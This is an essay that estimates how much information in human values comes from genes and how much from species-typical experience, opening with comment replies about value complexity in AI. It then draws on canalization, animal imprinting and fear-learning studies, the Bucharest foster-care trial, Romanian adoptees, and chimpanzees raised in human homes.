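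The commenter who brought up elephants made the same objection about the single direction for goodness in a language model. The person who had cited that direction agreed, and suggested that the content lies in the weights that connect it to everything else the model has learned. Some of these models have about eight billion weights, so at one byte each, a decent approximation of goodness must fit into 8 gigabytes. This upper bound is about ten times the capacity of the genome, but it has the advantage of describing something that runs on an ordinary computer. Most of the 8 gigabytes presumably store information about other subjects.

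The essay proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over roughly the first 150 comparisons between pairs of options, and slowly after that. This result would be good evidence that a few numbers capture how one person's priorities differ from another's. It would not show how long a description of the options and their meaning has to be, because whoever makes the predictions already understands the questions.

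In another reply, a commenter argued that a brain with simple rewards can learn complicated values from complicated experience, just as an AI with a simple training objective can, so the length of the reward function is a poor bound on the length of what the brain learns. The commenter also doubted that a genetic bottleneck was needed to explain whatever simplicity values do have, since any effective learning algorithm has to favor simple solutions.

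Gunnar_Zarncke responded that the claim was only about architecture, namely that evolved creatures with limited resources compress their objectives through a narrow interface. If so, human motives may be easier to infer than those of an AI designed without such an interface, however many bits human values contain.

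## Why people raised differently end up with similar motives

Experience can in principle supply most of the information in an adult's values, but people's basic motives seem to vary much less than their childhoods. A girl raised in a herding camp and a boy raised in a tower block will probably both dislike being left out, want others to think well of them, and grieve for their dead. Perhaps development produces similar motives despite differences in upbringing. Or perhaps the two childhoods have more in common than they appear to, and some of the information comes from shared conditions that are so ordinary they are easy to overlook.

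### Development that resists disturbance

Biologists call the first possibility canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance. The term comes from the geneticist C. H. Waddington, who gave an early statement of the idea in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1942). A decade later, in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, he described canalization as a product of natural selection, which favors embryos that form more or less normal organs even when their genes or surroundings are slightly abnormal.

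Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a slope with valleys. If a small push sends the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back. Under the slope, pegs that represent genes hold ropes that pull the surface into shape. Vecchi and Santos (2023), in *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction*, point out that if only a genetic change can alter the pull of the ropes, the genome alone fixes what the organism could become. They reject that view and argue that the environment helps determine what the organism could become, as well as which of those possibilities occurs.

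Gottlieb (1991) was harsher in *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, calling the landscape an empty metaphor that had kept psychologists from studying how development works. He also considered Waddington a strict genetic determinist. That is probably unfair, since *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* notes that Waddington also showed that the environment influences canalization.

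A canalized trait need not be universal. In some turtle species, eggs kept above about 30°C develop into females and cooler eggs into males. Development settles on one sex or the other over a wide range of temperatures, so both outcomes are canalized and neither is universal. A trait may also be universal only because nobody has met the conditions that would change it. Scurvy was rare among people with fresh food, but it became common among sailors once ships began to stay at sea for months.

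A canalized trait can still be learned. Nearly every child learns to talk, whether the adults nearby chat to babies or mostly ignore them. A callus involves no learning, but it isn't canalized, because it depends directly on how much the skin gets rubbed.

Whether a trait develops normally also depends on the type of disturbance. Human limbs form normally in wombs that differ in many ways, but the drug thalidomide can deform them badly. A canalized trait is one that withstands some range of disturbances, and this resistance may come from genes, regular experience or both.

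### Meanings of "innate"

Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examine possible definitions of "innate" and find none entirely satisfactory. "Present at birth" fails because babies learn in the womb, and because much sexual and parental behavior that people consider innate appears only in adults. "Genetically determined" describes no trait, since genes never build one alone, and "genetically influenced" is too broad because it describes them all. "Appears reliably at a certain age" can also describe learned traits.

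The philosopher Ariew proposes that innateness is best understood as canalization. This makes innateness a matter of degree, which researchers can test by disturbing development and observing the result. *Irretrievably confused?* (2009) instead defines a trait as innate if the environment does not induce it. Whether the environment induces a trait depends on the comparison being made. For instance, a cool nest explains why a turtle is male rather than female, but not why it has a shell.

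Either definition could work if people used it consistently. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has argued that the everyday notion of innateness combines the ideas that a trait is typical of the species, that it is hard to change, and that the organism is somehow meant to have it. People who establish one of these tend to assume the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts how the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained in 1919 about a writer who posited an instinct of pugnacity and concluded that war would always be necessary. Psychologists of that period disagreed about how many instincts humans have, and their lists ranged from two to 110.

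When estimating how much information about human values is in the DNA, it is risky to infer that a motive is encoded there because everyone has it and it is hard to change. Mameli and Bateson think that whether such properties go together is an empirical question, which researchers have mostly neglected because they assumed the answer.

### Ducklings that had never heard themselves

A mallard duckling hatched in an incubator that has never heard an adult will approach a loudspeaker playing a mallard mother's call rather than one playing a wood duck's. Mallard ducklings respond to the call's rhythm of about four notes per second, while wood ducklings respond to notes that fall in pitch around 1,200 hertz. The preference looks like a clear case of instinct, because every normal duckling shows it and no adult has taught it.

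But ducklings call to one another before they hatch, and these calls contain the same features in rough form. When Gottlieb muted mallard embryos and kept them from hearing their siblings, the ducklings lacked the usual sharp preference for their own species' call. They could also become attached to another species' call, and would then choose it over a mallard call played at the same time.

Harshaw, Tourgeman and Lickliter (2008) report in *Stimulus Contingency and the Malleability of Species-Typical Auditory Preferences* that ducklings with normal voices had to hear a chicken's call for 11 to 30 hours before it disrupted their preference for the mallard's. Similar exposure completely redirected the mute ducklings' preference. So hearing its own voice both sharpens a duckling's response to its own species and protects it from attachment to others. Gottlieb called this experiential canalization,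 because ordinary experience provided the buffering that psychologists had credited to genes.

Harshaw and colleagues then looked for a faster way to shift a preference, this time in bobwhite quail. A day after hatching, each chick in one group spent five minutes in an arena where a loudspeaker played the maternal call of the Japanese quail in response to the chick's own calls. Each chick in a second group heard the same calls on the same schedule as a partner in the first group, so the timing did not depend on its own behavior. The next day, each chick could approach either species' maternal call.

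| Five minutes of training | Chicks that responded | Preferred own species | Preferred Japanese quail | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Japanese quail call in answer to the chick | 37 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Same calls, unrelated to the chick's behavior | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Chicks lost their preference for their own species after a loudspeaker answered their calls with those of a foreign species for five minutes. Hearing the same sounds without being answered did not have this effect. Longer sessions had no greater effect, but when the loudspeaker answered only some of a chick's calls, at irregular intervals, the chicks came to prefer the foreign species. In the wild, the adult that answers a chick is normally its mother, so chicks rarely lose the preference this way.

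The duckling needs to hear the calls, but its genome also builds the voice that makes them. Like the taste of mother's milk, the calls add almost nothing to K(E|G), so the mallard result does not support the conclusion that the genome lacks information the duckling has to get from experience.

### Fear learned from a frightened companion

A monkey's fear of snakes depends on something outside the monkey. The spliced videotapes that made a frightened monkey appear to be reacting to either snakes or flowers come from a series of experiments that includes Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*. The first experiment in that paper used 22 monkeys raised in a laboratory:

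1. Each monkey learned to reach over an object in an open box to take food. The researchers timed the reach, up to a limit of 60 seconds, and recorded 12 signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage.
2. Before training, monkeys reached over toy snakes or artificial flowers about as quickly as over wooden blocks.
3. One group then watched the snake tapes and the other the flower tapes. Both sets showed the same two monkeys, which stayed calm when the object was a block.
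4. After 12 sessions over three to four weeks, the researchers repeated the test with real toys and flowers.

Each monkey watched 12 minutes of apparent terror per session, or about two and a half hours in all. Afterward the snake group was much slower to reach over a toy snake and showed more distress, while the flower group reached over flowers as readily as before.

A second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each observer saw one toy paired with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm one. Observers learned to fear the crocodile only when it was paired with the frightened monkey, so seeing a frightened animal was not enough by itself to make them nervous of reptiles. They did not learn to fear the rabbit in either case. If anything, those that had seen it paired with the frightened monkey were less disturbed by it at the end.

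Cook and Mineka also report that in earlier work monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signaled food as when snakes did. Monkeys can therefore learn about flowers, but they do not easily learn to fear them. Since the monkeys had never met a snake, a crocodile, a flower or a rabbit, the bias very likely comes from evolution. It is less certain which feature they recognize. The toys did not move, smell or feel slimy, and Cook and Mineka found no obvious clue in the results.

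One of the two models on the tapes had grown up in the laboratory and learned its fear by watching other monkeys, so a monkey that learns the fear this way can pass it on. A colony that lost every frightened member might therefore lose the fear within a generation, with no change in its DNA, until some monkey learned it again from its own bad experience.

### Why surveys miss a constant input

In a simplified example, 100 wild monkeys have all seen others panic at snakes and fear them, while 100 laboratory monkeys have never seen this and are not afraid. All 200 have the same genetic bias toward learning to fear snakes. Within each group, there are no differences in fear for genes or upbringing to explain. When the groups are pooled, half the monkeys are afraid, so fear has an entropy of one bit, and knowing where a monkey grew up provides the whole bit. Genes still provide none because all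 the monkeys share the bias, but without it the wild monkeys might have been no more afraid of snakes than of flowers.

Almost every child who survives has had someone to feed it, hold it and talk to it. These conditions are part of the species-typical environment, which is what nearly every member of a species experiences while growing up. Twin studies and surveys of values across countries cannot detect the effect of these conditions, because nearly everyone they study grew up with them. Evidence has to come from cases where the conditions were missing, such as children in severely neglectful institutions. A machine that had an exact copy of human drives but grew up without these conditions might fail to develop a motive, even if every survey had found that motive to be universal.

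In 1987 the neuroscientist William Greenough and his colleagues distinguished how the brain uses experience that almost everyone shares from how it uses experience that makes individuals different. In experience-expectant development, the young brain grows more connections than it will keep, and input that almost every member of the species receives at about that age determines which survive. A kitten that has one eye covered for some weeks in its first months may remain almost blind in that eye, though the eye itself is healthy. In experience-dependent development, the brain can form connections throughout life in response to what a particular animal encounters. Rats that live with companions and a changing supply of toys grow more connections per neuron in the visual cortex than rats in bare cages.

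The same event can provide both experience that is common to nearly all childhoods and experience that varies between households. A baby listening to its grandmother hears human speech, as almost all babies do, and also hears Portuguese. The common part can be described briefly, since a phrase like "light with edges in it" or "an adult who answers" covers millions of childhoods, whereas the words, recipes and grudges of each household have to be recorded separately. But these short phrases may be incomplete, because no one knows how detailed an adult's answers must be to have their normal effect on a baby.

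### Moving information out of the genome

When a signal is always available from another source, evolution can stop encoding it in the genome. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, call this developmental compression. A process in the embryo that once relied on a signal encoded in the genome comes to rely on the same signal from another process or from the surroundings, so the genome has less to specify.

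Vitamin C illustrates the principle outside the brain. Most mammals make their own. The ancestors of monkeys, apes and humans ate plenty of fruit, so a mutation that disabled one of the necessary genes did them little harm. Their diet supplied enough vitamin C for tens of millions of years, but sailors whose food lacked it developed scurvy.

Information can also move from the environment into the genome. Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which made some of them develop wings without a particular cross-vein, and he bred from the flies that responded. After more than a dozen generations, some flies lacked the vein even without being heated. He called this genetic assimilation, because the flies' genes now produced in ordinary conditions a trait that had been a response to the environment.

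Developmental compression could shorten a genome without changing the total information behind an animal's motives. Kaznatcheev and Kording give a reason to expect some of that information to be missing from the genome, but they do not measure how often such compression happens or estimate how much is missing. Selection would presumably keep in the genome anything the surroundings supplied unreliably.

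### Do genes carry information in a special sense?

Developmental systems theory rejects the attempt to divide information between genes and surroundings. Susan Oyama set out the theory in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), and Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray developed it in the 1990s. It treats an organism as the product of many interacting resources, including genes, cell structures, parents and nests. Its best-known claim, called parity, is that there is no principled distinction between genes and all the other causes, so it is wrong to say that genes carry the information for a trait while everything else merely provides support.

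The argument borrows from communication theory. An engineer who wants to know what a signal conveys holds the channel steady and varies the source. If a biologist holds the surroundings steady and varies the genes, the genes look like the source, but the biologist can just as well hold the genes steady and vary the surroundings. Temperature supplies the one bit that decides sex among turtle eggs from nests on either side of 30°C, and the sperm's X or Y chromosome supplies the same amount of information among human embryos, with much the same outcome.

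Mameli and Bateson add that attempts to define genetic information for whole traits have not worked. If a gene carries information about a trait because the two are correlated, then many things other than genes also carry information about it. If a gene carries that information because natural selection favored it for producing the trait, then a new harmful mutation carries no information about the disorder it causes. They accept that DNA codes for proteins, but they don't think anyone has extended the notion of a code to behavior.

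The main reply is that causes can differ in how finely they control their effects. The philosopher James Woodward compared a radio's power switch with its tuning dial. Both are necessary for hearing the news, but the dial selects among many stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off. Woodward called this difference specificity. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores whether it explains why biologists call some causes instructive and others permissive. A single protein can set off the growth of an entire body part. If the protein has only two relevant states, present and absent, it conveys at most one bit about the result, however complicated the body part is.

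Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, turned the idea into a quantity. It is the mutual information between a cause C and an effect T when someone sets C, rather than just observing it:

specificity = H(T) − H(T|C set by intervention).

They showed that this number is well defined only if we specify how often C takes each of its values. Temperature has a specificity of one bit for sex when turtle eggs are split evenly between 28°C and 32°C, but zero bits when all the eggs are at 32°C.

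DNA often scores well on this measure because its sequence can vary in an enormous number of ways, many of which produce different proteins. But other parts of the cell can rival it. In splicing, the cell cuts up an RNA copy of a gene and joins some of the pieces. One fruit fly gene can yield 38,016 different products this way, so choosing one takes up to 15 bits. The gene's DNA is essentially the same in every cell of a single fly, so it explains none of the differences between cells. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that there are serious challenges to singling out genes as the specific causes of development. Weber replies in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that defenders of the special role of genes can meet these challenges.

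Griffiths and colleagues' measure assigns bits only to what varies in a stated population. This is sensible for explaining why one turtle is male and another female, but, like heritability, the measure assigns nothing to a gene or an upbringing that everyone shares.

A description of the whole trait avoids that problem, and there parity is partly right. Mathematicians can prove that, apart from a small correction,

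K(G) + K(E|G) = K(E) + K(G|E).

Suppose the relevant part of a genome G takes 100 bits to describe and the relevant experience E also takes 100, but the two together take only 170 because 30 bits appear in both. Whichever is described first takes 100 bits, and the other adds 70. Both orders are equally valid mathematically. The rhythm of a duckling's call belongs to the shared 30 bits, since someone could work it out from either the genome or the sounds in the egg.

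Changing the order reassigns only the shared bits, though. The 70 bits of experience that the genome does not predict are credited to experience in either order, and the limit on genetic information still holds. Anyone trying to reproduce human motives would have to supply all 170 bits, minus whatever the new learner would pick up anyway. A robot moving around in gravity and daylight would encounter some of the species-typical environment without help, but it would not encounter a frightened companion unless someone arranged for one.

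## What severe early deprivation shows

Researchers cannot ethically deprive babies of care to see which motives fail to develop. Harry Harlow did this to infant monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Romanian state did nearly the same to thousands of children. Both provide evidence of which motives depend on care, but it is harder to tell how much information the care supplies.

### Harlow's monkeys

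Harlow took rhesus monkeys from their mothers the day after birth and gave each one two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* recounts that the monkeys spent far more time with the cloth mother, even though only the wire one had food. This is evidence against the assumption, held by many psychologists of the 1950s, that an infant loves its mother because she feeds it. The wish for something soft to cling to is therefore a good candidate for an innate drive separate from hunger.

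Harlow also raised infant monkeys in total isolation. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines this as keeping an infant in a cage where it cannot see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. Isolated monkeys rocked, bit themselves and withdrew from other monkeys. Females that grew up without mothers often ignored or attacked their first infants. All these monkeys had enough to eat, so malnutrition cannot explain their behavior.

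The harm looked permanent at first, because isolated monkeys did not recover in the company of normal monkeys their own age. Stephen Suomi and Harlow then put four males, each isolated for six months, with younger, normally raised females. According to *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a review of treatments for traumatized animals, the males' social behavior resembled that of normal monkeys after six months together. Melinda Novak and Harlow achieved similar results with monkeys isolated for a year.

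The younger monkeys may have succeeded because they clung to the isolated males instead of attacking them. Isolation had evidently not destroyed the males' capacity for social behavior, and young companions with no special skill were enough to bring it out.

### The Bucharest trial

In the early 2000s many abandoned Romanian children still lived in large institutions with rotating staff. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) found serious disturbances of attachment in institutionalized children aged 12 to 31 months. Those who received better care were more likely to have formed an attachment. Better care may have helped them form one, but staff may also give more attention to a child who responds to them.

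The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to care at random. According to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023), the researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew lots to send 68 of the remaining children to foster care and leave 68 in usual care. The children's average age was about 22 months. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the project recruited 56 families and gave them regular support from social workers.

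Romanian officials made all later decisions about where the children lived, and by age 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had moved to families. The researchers kept comparing the groups as originally assigned, so their results probably understate the effect of staying in an institution.

The project tracked two kinds of attachment problem. Withdrawn children have no favorite caregiver, seldom seek comfort and respond little when someone offers it. Indiscriminately friendly children show little wariness of strangers and may walk off with one. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Foster Care and Institutional Care for Children*, caregivers' answers in interviews produced these average scores, where higher means more signs of a problem:

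| Group | Withdrawn (0–10): start | 30 months | 8 years | Indiscriminate (0–6): start | 30 months | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2.71 | 2.34 | 1.52 | 2.56 | 2.09 | 1.38 |
| Foster care | 2.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.61 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Never in an institution | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The foster children's withdrawn behavior largely resolved. By the 30-month assessment, after an average of only eight months with their foster families, most of the gap between them and children who had never lived in an institution had closed. The two groups' scores matched at 42 and 54 months, though a small difference reappeared at age 8.

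Indiscriminate friendliness also declined, but the foster group stayed above the never-institutionalized group at every follow-up. The never-institutionalized children were not randomly assigned, so some of that gap may have other causes, such as conditions before birth. The behavior also does not always persist. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* cites more recent work in which both kinds of problem tended to decline after children moved to families.

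The 2023 analysis combined about 7,000 observations up to ages 16 to 18. Foster care reduced withdrawn behavior by 0.61 standard deviations and indiscriminate friendliness by 0.35. It raised IQ by 0.39 standard deviations and physical growth by 0.28, and reduced anxiety and depression by 0.22. It had no clear overall effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Most of the information about symptoms came from caregivers, and foster parents may describe their children more generously than institution staff do.

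The benefits have lasted into adulthood. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that the foster group coped better with everyday life at 18, and that the quality of their care statistically accounted for the difference. Researchers have since examined participants at about age 22, but they measured blood pressure and metabolism, not motives.

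### Adoptees in England

Soon after Romania's communist regime fell in December 1989, British families began adopting children from the country's institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian adoptees and 52 children adopted within the UK before the age of six months. The Romanian children had experienced up to 43 months of deprivation, and *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* gives the average as 12.5 months. A few of them had come directly from families rather than institutions.

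The children were not randomly assigned, but the circumstances limited selection. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that they entered institutions at about ten days old on average. That is too early for most disabilities to have been the reason. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that almost no child left before the regime fell, so how long a child was deprived depended mainly on when the child was born. Adoptive parents may still have preferred the healthier children among those available.

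The risk of lasting problems rose in a step at about six months of deprivation. Romanian children with less deprivation had roughly the same low risk as the UK adoptees. Those with more were more likely to have autistic-type symptoms, ADHD-like problems, indiscriminate friendliness and emotional difficulties in their early twenties, but their early cognitive impairment had not persisted. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* reports that this follow-up included 72 people with more than six months of deprivation and 92 with less or none. The researchers found no sign that the people who had dropped out were unusual.

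The Bucharest researchers compared children placed in foster families before and after 24 months of age. Those placed earlier showed fewer signs of indiscriminate behavior at 30 and 54 months, but not at 42 months or 8 years. Timing made no significant difference to withdrawn behavior. Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues (2010) also found in *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* that children placed earlier were more likely to be securely attached at 42 months. The benefits of earlier placement for IQ and mental health had faded by adolescence.

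The researchers chose 24 months because it divided the foster group roughly in half, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a biological deadline. It is also compatible with the six-month step among the adoptees, because the youngest child in the Bucharest foster group was nearly seven months old at placement. If the first six months matter most for wariness of strangers, that period had already passed for every child in the trial.

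### Reward and concern for others

Attachment is a motive directed at particular people. Response to reward is more basic, because the brain uses reward to learn what to want. If care changes how strongly the brain responds to reward, experience alters the value generators as well as the values they produce.

Some evidence links severe early deprivation to weaker responses to reward. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports tests of the Bucharest children at about age 12. Children in the usual-care group responded less to rewards and were worse at picking up patterns without instruction than those in the foster group, and both weaknesses were associated with later depression and trouble with peers. *Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry* describes a brain-scan study of 12 Romanian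 adoptees whose ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, reacted weakly when they expected money. This second study is much weaker evidence because its sample was tiny and the adoptees differed from the comparison group in other ways.

Callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or of concern about other people's suffering, are closer to what people ordinarily call values. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, measured these traits in 95 children from the trial and 50 who had never lived in an institution, when the children were nearly 13. Those with a history of institutional care scored higher. Foster care lowered boys' scores, but the researchers did not find the same benefit in girls. Among boys, the effect seemed to depend on how caregivers responded to a child's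 distress rather than on their general warmth.

The adoptee study offers less support. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, compared the most callous fifth of their sample with the rest and found no statistically significant difference in time spent in institutions (P = 0.08). They still concluded that deprivation can produce these traits. That may be true, but a cut-off set at the top fifth of the sample cannot show whether adoptees are more callous than other people. By their parents' reports, only 3 of 22 high scorers had conduct disorder, a pattern of serious misbehavior, so a lack of concern for others need not lead to cruelty or crime.

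### Missing input or damage

A child in a bad institution lacks a devoted caregiver, but may also lack enough food, conversation, play and medical treatment. Prolonged stress may harm the growing brain. A motive might therefore fail to appear because the child never received an input that development needed, or because deprivation injured the circuits that produce the motive. Only the first explanation would show that care supplies information, since an injury such as a blow to the head can change what someone wants without being a source of human values.

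Recovery helps to separate these explanations. If a motive appears soon after a child gets a family, deprivation did not destroy the circuits for it. Withdrawn children recover fairly well by this test, as Harlow's monkeys did in their social behavior. Some of these children may have had the motive all along but no chance to show it, since a child can hardly prefer one caregiver when the staff change with every shift.

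A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because two different causes could produce the same behavior in adulthood. The indiscriminate friendliness that persists in some adoptees could result from an injury. It could also mean that the brain learns whom to trust during a limited period, and that the right input came too late.

Malnutrition is easier to check. In 2008, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and his colleagues reported that long institutional deprivation led to worse outcomes even among Romanian adoptees who had not been underweight on arrival. Stress is much harder to isolate, because a caregiver who comforts a frightened baby both provides an experience and reduces stress. The results for boys' callousness fit the idea that such comforting matters, but the trial did not randomly assign caregivers to be responsive or warm.

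### Large effects and few bits

Even where missing care is clearly the cause, the size of its effect doesn't show how much information the care contained. Care might work like the power switch on Woodward's radio, starting a developmental program whose details are mostly in the genome.

The Bucharest trial randomly assigned children to foster care or usual care with equal odds. Knowing a child's group could therefore provide at most one bit of information about attachment, even if every foster child had become attached to someone and no child in usual care had.

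The actual effect corresponds to much less information. A gap of 0.61 standard deviations between two groups of equal size accounts for about 9% of the variance in withdrawn signs (0.61²/4). The formula that converts heritability into mutual information then gives about 0.07 bits. That number is only illustrative, because the formula assumes scores follow a bell curve and these bunch near zero.

The 0.07 bits also doesn't measure how much information foster parents supplied. The draw decided which kind of home a child went to, and the home then supplied a language, meals, stories and rules. An input can also contain a lot of information and have almost no effect on these measures. If a child's foster parents spoke Hungarian instead of Romanian, nearly every word the child learned would be different, but the attachment score might be the same.

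To learn how much information care supplies, researchers would have to vary it as well as remove it. If very different caregivers all produce the same motive, care mainly triggers that motive, whereas if the motive changes with the details of the care, those details supply information. The Bucharest results suggest that care mainly triggers the basic capacity to form an attachment, since signs of withdrawn behaviour fell on average across 56 families that must have differed in many ways. But which person a child becomes attached to depends on who is there, and the genome cannot contain that person's face or voice.

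Reduced response to reward may also take few bits to describe. If deprivation weakens the response to every reward by the same proportion, the change can be described with one number, even though it could affect everything a person later wants.

### Genie and other isolated children

In 1970, authorities in Los Angeles County discovered a 13-year-old girl, now known as Genie, whose father had kept her confined to a bedroom since before she was two. He had often tied her to a chair and had beaten her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered English grammar. Her case is famous partly because it looks like a deprivation experiment that would be unethical to run.

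Genie's case is weak evidence about motives, because nobody knows what she would have been like with a normal upbringing. Her father believed she was intellectually disabled, and experts have never agreed on whether he was right. She suffered hunger and violence as well as isolation, and was abused again in a later foster home. She became fond of some of her carers, but we cannot tell from her case whether the capacity for affection survives isolation in most children, or whether her first year and a half of life had been enough to establish it.

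The psychologist Jarmila Koluchová followed Czech twin boys who recovered from severe deprivation. Their stepmother had shut them away from about 18 months to seven years of age. They could barely speak when the authorities found them, but they grew up with normal intelligence and good relationships. Perhaps they recovered because they were younger than Genie when they were found, or because they had each other. There are too few of these children, and too many differences between them, to tell. Strange or dramatic outcomes also get more attention than ordinary recoveries.

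### From social motives to moral values

None of this evidence measures moral values directly. The Bucharest interviews recorded whether a child sought comfort or would leave with a stranger, not what the child thought people owed one another. Measures of callousness come closest, because someone who feels nothing at another person's pain lacks a common reason for acting well. But a kind person can be wrong about what is fair, and two equally kind people can disagree about eating meat.

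The trial was also poorly suited to detecting what culture adds to moral judgement. Children in both groups grew up in Romania, mostly among people who shared a language, laws and religious customs. Comparing the groups cannot detect norms that both absorbed, and a twin study within one country has the same limit. The adoptees who went to England changed countries as well as caregivers, and probably absorbed English ideas about manners, religion and fairness. But the study of these adoptees mainly measured symptoms and abilities, which do not show what those ideas were.

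## What apes raised by humans show

A chimpanzee raised in a family home gets the ordinary human care that children in bad institutions lacked, but it doesn't have human genes. If human surroundings were enough to produce human motives, the chimpanzee should grow up wanting roughly what a child wants.

The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg had read about children reportedly found living wild who never fully learned civilized habits. As with Genie, an early disability could explain this just as well as their upbringing could. Nobody could test this by abandoning a human baby in the wild, so the Kelloggs did the reverse and brought a baby ape into their home.

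### Gua and Donald

Gua, a chimpanzee, was seven and a half months old when she left her mother in 1931 and joined the family of Winthrop Kellogg, whose son Donald was ten months old. For nine months she wore clothes, sat in a high chair and heard the same praise and scolding as Donald. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) describes an animal with strong social feelings. For about a month she hardly let go of Winthrop's trouser leg. When he went out, she dragged his old coveralls around the house until he came back. Nothing upset her more than being alone. She ran to Donald when he cried and often slapped whoever was carrying him. He hugged her when she had been scolded.

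Gua was also more obedient than Donald, though her obedience did not last. When told to stop biting the wall, she stopped at once but often started again a moment later. Donald was slower to stop but less likely to resume. At 11 months, Gua carried a forbidden toy block behind a piece of furniture and checked whether anyone was watching before she chewed it. The Kelloggs thought she was trying to satisfy her superiors, without any idea that the act itself was wrong. They saw no sign of a conscience in Donald either.

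Gua learned to eat with a spoon and drink from a glass earlier than most children. At first she understood more spoken phrases than Donald, but by the end he responded to 68 and she to 58. She never spoke, and she was worse than Donald at imitation. In one of the clearest cases of copying, Donald took up Gua's food bark and used it more promptly than she did.

Kellogg and Kellogg credited the household with many of the ways Gua resembled or surpassed a child, but they could not trace any of her departures from human behavior specifically to the household. This is two people's judgement of one animal, and the study ended when Gua was 16 months old and Donald 19 months. At that age even a child shows little of what adults call values.

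### Words, signs and sentences

Most later projects lasted longer but concentrated on language.

| Ape | Age when human rearing began | How long it lasted | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gua | 7½ months | 9 months | Kept pace with a child except in speech and imitation |
| Viki | First weeks of life | About 6½ years, until her death | Spoke about four words |
| Washoe | About 10 months | About 4 years in the first project | Used 132 signs |
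| Nim | About 2 weeks | Nearly 4 years | Combined signs without clear grammar |
| Kanzi (a bonobo) | About 6 months, alongside his adoptive mother | Most of his life | Understood many spoken sentences |

Keith and Catherine Hayes spent years shaping the lips of Viki, a chimpanzee, with their hands so that she could whisper words such as "mama" and "cup". Allen and Beatrix Gardner suspected that speech was the wrong test for a chimpanzee, so they taught Washoe signs from American Sign Language instead.

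Herbert Terrace set out to confirm that a chimpanzee could make sentences, and his team recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs from Nim. He first thought he had succeeded, but when he studied films of the lessons he found that Nim's longer strings mostly repeated the same few signs, and that nearly 40% of Nim's signing copied something the teacher had just signed. Nim's average also stayed below two signs, whereas a child's sentences get steadily longer. Defenders of the earlier work replied that Nim had a less human childhood than Washoe, with about 60 teachers and many lessons in a bare room. This criticism of Nim's upbringing is fair, but it doesn't show that Washoe had grammar.

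Kanzi learned to use a keyboard of symbols by watching people try to teach his adoptive mother. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he could not have guessed what to do from habit. He carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl named Alia. Kanzi could tell a request to put a tomato in some oil from a request to put oil in a tomato. But when a sentence asked for two things, such as the tomato and the oil, he usually brought only one. He got about a fifth of these requests right, compared with about two-thirds for Alia. She later learned far more grammar than he ever did.

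### What the apes wanted

The language projects contain some evidence about the apes' motives, because they recorded what the apes used their words for. About 96% of Kanzi's utterances in one large sample were requests. In 2005 Esteban Rivas analyzed the signing of five chimpanzees, including Washoe, and also found that they signed mainly to get things. Young children make plenty of requests too, but they also point at a dog just so that someone else will look at it. The training may explain part of the difference, since it often rewarded apes for asking.

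Helping looks more similar in the two species. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months and three young chimpanzees raised by people. When an adult dropped something and reached for it without success, both children and chimpanzees often handed it over without a reward. The children also helped with other problems, such as opening a cabinet for someone whose hands were full, but the chimpanzees did not reliably help with these. Chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary later helped people they did not know, so the motive probably doesn't depend on growing up in a human family.

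Evidence of teaching comes mainly from Washoe. She adopted an infant, Loulis, and for several years people used almost no signs around him. He learned dozens of signs from her and other chimpanzees. Observers reported that she sometimes molded his hand into a sign, as people had done to teach her. These incidents were rare. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, a 2025 review, finds little evidence of explicit teaching among apes, as adults mostly just let the young watch.

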